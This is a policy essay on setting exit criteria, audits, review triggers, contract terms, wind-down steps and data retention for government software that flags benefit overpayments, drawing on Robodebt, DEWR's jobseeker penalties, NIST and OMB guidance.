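### Measuring the work before the software arrives

Suppose a benefits agency plans to use software to flag 20,000 claims a year as possible overpayments. In the year before launch, its officers choose 6,000 claims to check and find an overpayment in 1,800 of them, or 30 per cent. The agency takes this rate as its baseline and adopts an exit criterion: the agency must stop using the software if fewer than 30 per cent of its flags prove correct.

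Vought already requires US federal agencies to make a similar comparison. They must support the expected benefit of high-impact AI with metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare it with their existing processes. The agency has to collect figures on staff results before launch, because there may be none to collect once the software has taken over.

Thirty per cent is a low standard, since a system that only just meets it flags 14,000 people a year who owe nothing. That might be tolerable if a flag only prompted an officer to look at a payslip already on file, but it would be indefensible if a flag stopped someone's benefit. NIST recommends that organisations document how much risk they will tolerate and examine the financial and other harm that errors cause. An enforcement agency should do this separately for each consequence of a flag, and set a much higher threshold for a debt or a suspension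 than for a request for information.

The criterion also has to define a correct flag. A workable definition is a flag that identifies an overpayment the agency could prove to a tribunal. A claimant's failure to reply doesn't prove an overpayment, although Robodebt often treated it as agreement. The agency should publish the definition, the sample size and the review date before it switches the software on.

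### Who can stop the system, and who can work without it

NIST recommends that organisations give named people responsibility for deactivating AI whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". That wording is too narrow for enforcement systems, because Robodebt did what its designers intended and was still unlawful. Those people should also be able to stop a system when there is serious doubt about whether it is legal.

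US agencies must name the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact tool, and Vought encourages them to pick someone who is accountable for the results the tool is meant to deliver. That person knows the work well, but may also have the most to lose if the tool ends. It would be safer to make stopping easier than continuing. Either the programme manager or the chief lawyer could halt new decisions alone, but a senior official outside the programme would have to sign any renewal.

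Neither official will want to halt the system if nobody can do the work without it. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to write and test continuity plans, but those plans are meant to keep critical systems running during a disruption. It also recommends a way to return to the last stable version of the software. This helps after a faulty update, but it would not have helped with Robodebt, because every version averaged people's income. NIST recommends considering viable alternatives that do not use AI, which is closer to what an agency needs.

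The simplest way to preserve the fallback process is to keep using it. The agency could give officers a random 5 per cent of claims to screen without seeing the software's scores. The officers would stay in practice, and their results would give the agency an up-to-date baseline each year. One office could also work for a week each year with the software switched off. None of the agencies in these cases appears to have done either routinely.

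### What the contract has to secure

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. Bringing old systems under the new terms at renewal is better than permanently exempting them, at least where there is a vendor.

| What the agency will need | What M-25-22 provides | What the agency still has to negotiate |
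|---|---|---|
| Its data in a usable form | Terms on moving data and models, and rights to code produced under the contract | A deadline for handing everything over |
| Tests the vendor cannot prepare for | Regular evaluation with the agency's own data, which the vendor should not be able to see | The right to publish the results |
| Warning of changes | A recommendation to consider requiring notice of new AI features | The right to refuse a change until the agency has tested it |
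| Control over what the vendor keeps | A ban on training commercial AI with non-public agency data, unless the agency agrees | Proof that the vendor has deleted its copies |
| Grounds for leaving | A recommendation to set "sunset criteria" where practicable | The right to leave without penalty if the system fails its exit criterion |

In the terms used here, OMB's sunset criteria are closer to a review clause without a date than to a sunset clause. OMB says that changes in cost, agency needs, the vendor's terms or the model's performance may be a sign that an agency should reconsider using the system. None of these changes automatically ends the system's use, and no particular result forces the agency to make a decision.

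The testing rights are more useful. Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation, and contracts must describe how the vendor does its own testing. But OMB protects only an agency's right to share the results internally. If a benefits agency wants to publish its error rate, it should put the right to do so in the contract before the vendor has seen a bad result.

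Agencies also need to keep test cases secret. When an agency cannot access a model, Vought allows it to give evaluation data to the vendor before launch and receive the results. That is reasonable when there is no alternative, but the agency should not reuse those cases, because the vendor could adjust the next version to do well on them.

### Checks and early reviews

Each quarter, auditors from outside the agency draw 250 flagged claims at random. OMB gives quarterly evaluation as one possible interval. A sample of 250 has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so one quarter's results can reveal a severe problem but are too imprecise to settle a close question. After a year, the auditors will have 1,000 cases and can make a more precise estimate.

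Some events should bring the review forward:

- parliament amends the law that the software applies
- the vendor retrains the model, or the agency adds a source of data
- a court, a tribunal or a lawyer questions the method, even in a draft opinion
- the share of people who do not reply, or who win their appeals, moves outside a range set in advance
- the agency no longer has enough trained officers for the fallback process.

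When the law changes, the review has to compare the software with the new text, and a lawyer who did not work on the amendment should do it. A notice of the change is not enough. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its audit and risk committee hears twice a year about new laws and policies that affect the department. Nobody noticed in 2022 that replacing "must" with "may" had made automatic cancellations unlawful.

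US agencies must already set procedures for reassessing high-impact AI after a significant modification. In his memo, Vought defines this to include a change in the conditions or context of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An amended law could count as such a change, though he does not mention one. The memo also does not require agencies to stop using the tool during the reassessment. An agency could give the reviewer 30 days, then bar the software from making new decisions to cut, stop or reclaim someone's money until the review is complete.

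### A worked example of the audit

The auditors mix the year's 1,000 flagged claims with 500 that the software did not flag, and hide the scores so that the people examining the files cannot tell which claims were flagged. The examiners collect payslips and employers' records themselves instead of waiting for claimants to reply. In this example, they resolve every case and confirm an overpayment in 240 of the 1,000 flagged claims.

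The rate in the sample is 24 per cent. Another random sample would have produced a slightly different figure, so the auditors calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. If they repeated the audit many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

0.24 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 1,000) = 0.24 ± 0.026

The interval runs from about 21 to 27 per cent, entirely below 30 per cent, so the system fails its exit criterion. If each flag concerns a different person, the software wrongly flagged about 15,200 people that year, or between roughly 14,700 and 15,700 given the margin of error.

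| In one year | Software | Officers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged or chosen for checking | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Overpayments found | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| People wrongly selected | 15,200 | 4,200 |

If the agency retires the software, it will find about 3,000 fewer overpayments a year and wrongly flag about 11,000 fewer people. Some officials would accept the wrong flags to find the extra overpayments. They should have made that case before launch, when the agency chose the threshold, because a threshold they lower after the system has failed to meet it does not constrain their decision.

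### How many cases the auditors need

A small sample can't distinguish a bad system from an acceptable one. Suppose the true rate is 25 per cent. The agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that this differs from 30, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference, in either direction, when the true rate is exactly 30. The number of cases it needs is

[(1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)]² ≈ 640

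The number grows quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold.

| True rate | Cases needed to tell it from 30 per cent |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | About 150 |
| 25 per cent | About 640 |
| 28 per cent | About 4,100 |

A sample of 1,000 is therefore large enough to detect a rate of 25 per cent, but will often fail to detect a rate of 28 per cent. The agency must write a rule for close results before anyone sees the figures.

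| Confirmed out of 1,000 | 95 per cent interval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 272 or fewer | Entirely below 30 per cent | The system ends |
| 273 to 329 | Includes 30 per cent | The auditors examine another 1,000 flags |
| 330 or more | Entirely above 30 per cent | The system meets this criterion |

If the auditors had confirmed 285 flags, for example, the interval would have been about 26 to 31 per cent. They would then draw a second sample of 1,000, while officers checked the evidence behind every flag before the agency sent a letter. If the combined figure from both samples was below 30 per cent, the system would end, even if the interval still included 30. Without such a rule, managers could keep extending the audit until they got a result they liked. A wrong decision would also do limited harm, because the true rate would probably be close to the threshold.

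The figures for smaller groups are less precise. If 150 of the 1,000 flagged people are single parents, the margin of error for them is about seven points either way. An agency with a criterion for bias should draw extra cases from the groups it is concerned about.

### Manipulated measures and the cost of auditing

When a system's future depends on a number, its operators have a reason to improve that number by any available means. Suppose the auditors had confirmed 240 flags, rejected 680 and been unable to settle 80. The rate is 24 per cent if unsettled cases count as unconfirmed, 26 per cent if the agency leaves them out, and 32 per cent if it assumes that those people owed the money. The system fails under the first two definitions. Under the third, the interval includes 30 per cent, so the system stays in use while the auditors examine another 1,000 flags. The published definition therefore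 has to cover cases left unsettled for lack of evidence, and somebody other than the operator has to apply it.

Managers could also raise the rate by flagging only the most obvious cases. Fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but the agency would miss more overpayments, which the 500 unflagged claims in the audit help to reveal. Any single measure can be manipulated, but it is hard to raise the share of correct flags, reduce missed overpayments and improve the balance between groups all at once without making the system better.

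Auditing also takes staff away from other work. At two hours a file, 1,500 files take 3,000 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time auditors. If an hour costs €60, the audit costs €180,000, which is €9 for each of the year's 20,000 flags. Repairs can cost far more. The Point (2026) reported that Australia's government had announced A$44 million to fix known problems in the jobseeker penalty system, largely to pay for human decision-makers. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the law required some of those decision-makers anyway.

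Several US states gave up sunset reviews partly because of the work involved, and an agency with dozens of minor tools could run into the same problem if it audits them all equally. It should audit most thoroughly the systems that can take away someone's money or liberty. A tool that flags only 200 claims a year needs no sampling, because auditors can check every flag.

### The decision at the review date

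A reviewer needs independence and a wide enough brief. NIST accepts either outside assessors or internal experts who did not help develop the system, and Vought requires only a reviewer inside the agency. For a system that cuts benefits, an outsider is safer. The brief should include whether the system's decisions are lawful. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) examined the jobseeker system against operational policy, business rules and IT, and a separate DEWR review covered the legality of its decisions. Splitting the work is sensible if the same official has to read both reports before renewing the system.

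The decision-maker should publish the audit results, the estimated number of people wrongly flagged, the decision and the reasons for it. If nobody signs a renewal by the expiry date, the agency loses permission to use the software for new adverse decisions. The software should be unable to issue a notice without a current approval. It should keep paying benefits, because stopping them would harm the people the expiry date is meant to protect.

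Legislators have renewed most agencies and surveillance powers that came up for review, and officials might renew software just as routinely. A fixed criterion makes routine renewal harder, because a system that scores 24 per cent against a threshold of 30 per cent has clearly failed. If the law allows an override, the official who uses it should have to publish the reason, and the override should expire after 90 days. US waivers of AI safeguards, by contrast, can continue for as long as an official recertifies them each year.

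An official could still renew a failing system repeatedly, but each renewal would put on record that the agency knew the system was wrongly flagging about 15,200 people a year. Claimants, courts and journalists had no such figure for Robodebt. No one knows whether publishing such a figure would be enough to stop a system that brings in money, because none of these agencies has tried it.

### The order of the wind-down

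Once the decision is to retire the system, the agency should

1. stop new adverse decisions, including notices already waiting in a queue
2. suspend recovery of every debt that relies on the software
3. move open cases to staff, without the scores
4. notify the people affected
5. re-examine past decisions
6. recall data from other organisations
7. end the vendor's contract
8. verify that the system has stopped.

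The first two steps should happen on the same day, because every further deduction adds to the refunds. Before launch, an agency should build and test a way to freeze all recoveries, because Services Australia's computers could not do this for Robodebt.

Stopping the software leaves a gap in enforcement. In the example, the software would find about 1,200 overpayments in three months and the officers 450, so about 750 would be missed at first. The agency can keep the gap small by directing officers to the largest discrepancies and hiring temporary staff. It will probably find many of the missed overpayments later, because it can still legally check claims and the tax office still has the wage records. Money overpaid to fraudsters who have since left the country is lost. The agency has to weigh such losses against the roughly 3,800 people the software would wrongly flag in the same three months.

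Letters alone will not reach everyone. In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 24 per cent of the 964 jobseekers whose payments were unlawfully cancelled had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. The agency should also telephone, send text messages and ask community legal centres for help. People need a plain explanation of the original decision, what was wrong with it and what will happen next.

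The agency should also find old records itself. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had repaid 604 jobseekers about A$873,000 in total, or roughly A$1,450 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still judged the remedy unfair because people who had lost more had to find historical records to prove it, even though the department had caused the error. He recommended that DEWR invite people to describe their losses, and help them do so, before deciding on compensation.

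Suppose the retired software led to 25,000 debts. Re-examining them at two hours each would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 33 officers. Staff should start with people who are still paying and people who never replied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has suggested that DEWR consider large-scale remedies as well as individual ones. An agency could, for instance, cancel every debt for which its only evidence is the software's figure. Some people who did owe money would benefit, but people who owed nothing would not have to wait years for a decision.

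When an agency recalls data, each organisation that received it should confirm in writing that it has deleted the data and list any decisions it based on the data, so that it can reconsider them.

The contract comes near the end of the list because the vendor may hold logs that people need for their appeals. OMB advises that as soon as agencies decide not to extend a contract, they should agree with the vendor on the data format, a plan for any transfer and what could end their access.

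Finally, somebody outside the team should submit test claims that the old system would have flagged, watch at least one full payment cycle, and search other databases for leftover scores. A manager's order to stop is weak evidence that a system has stopped, since the jobseeker software cancelled 45 people's payments after such an order. The Digital Transformation Agency requires a final report on the shutdown and advises agencies to consider reviewing the system's performance over its lifetime. The Australian Government has since added instructions for AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, and tells agencies to shut down each agent securely.

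### Deleting data without destroying evidence

In its standard, the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to keep a retired system's records and to wipe its servers. An agency can do both if it moves the records first, but the standard does not specify which personal data count as records or how long to keep them.

Someone the software wrongly flagged may want the agency to delete every record of the accusation, but may also need those records to prove they were accused. London's police postponed deleting the Gangs Matrix data for this reason.

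The agency can resolve most of this by separating the data that staff use from the data that people need for appeals.

| Item | At shutdown | When appeals and compensation claims end |
|---|---|---|
| Live data feed | Disconnect it | Keep it disconnected |
| Scores and markers in staff databases | Copy them to a sealed archive and remove them from view | Delete the archived copy |
| Each person's source data, calculation and letters | Move them to the sealed archive | Delete them, except for unfinished cases |
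| Software versions and test results | Keep an offline copy with the auditors | Follow the law on public archives |
| Copies held by other organisations | Retrieve anything needed as evidence, then have the rest deleted | Check the written confirmations |

Somebody outside the enforcement team should control the sealed archive and open it only for the person concerned, a tribunal, auditors or the staff handling compensation. The time limit should start when the agency notifies a person, not when it switches off the software, because people can't appeal a score they don't know about. Once people have seen their file, they should be able to request its immediate deletion.

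Even a sealed archive holds records on thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and a later government might want to use them. The law that creates the archive should therefore forbid its use for enforcement and set a date for deleting it. The government can keep anonymous totals so that researchers can still see which groups the system flagged.

### Restarting after a pause

An agency may have good reason to pause a system and repair it instead of retiring it. Before a restart, it should meet all of these conditions:

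- An outside lawyer has compared the repaired software with the current law.
- A new blind audit, using claims that the programmers have not seen, has met the original exit criterion.
- The agency has notified the people whom the fault affected and has begun to compensate them.
- Enough officers can still run the fallback process if the system has to stop again.
- The agency has published the evidence at least 30 days before the restart.

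DEWR's restart of some jobseeker penalties in October 2026 would have failed the last condition, because the department did not publish its test results.

The agency can run the new audit without affecting anyone by letting the repaired software flag incoming claims while officers ignore the flags. If the repair has raised the true rate to 35 per cent, a sample of about 680 flags would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change from 30 per cent. After that, the agency should restart gradually. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to introduce AI in phases, for instance by starting with a small group of users. A benefits agency could begin with a tenth of its claims and have an officer approve every adverse decision.

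The pause also needs an expiry date, or it can last for years, as some in Australia have. If an agency has not met the conditions within 12 months, it should retire the system and begin the wind-down. If a complicated repair takes longer, the agency can propose the repaired software as a new system, with a new baseline and exit criterion.
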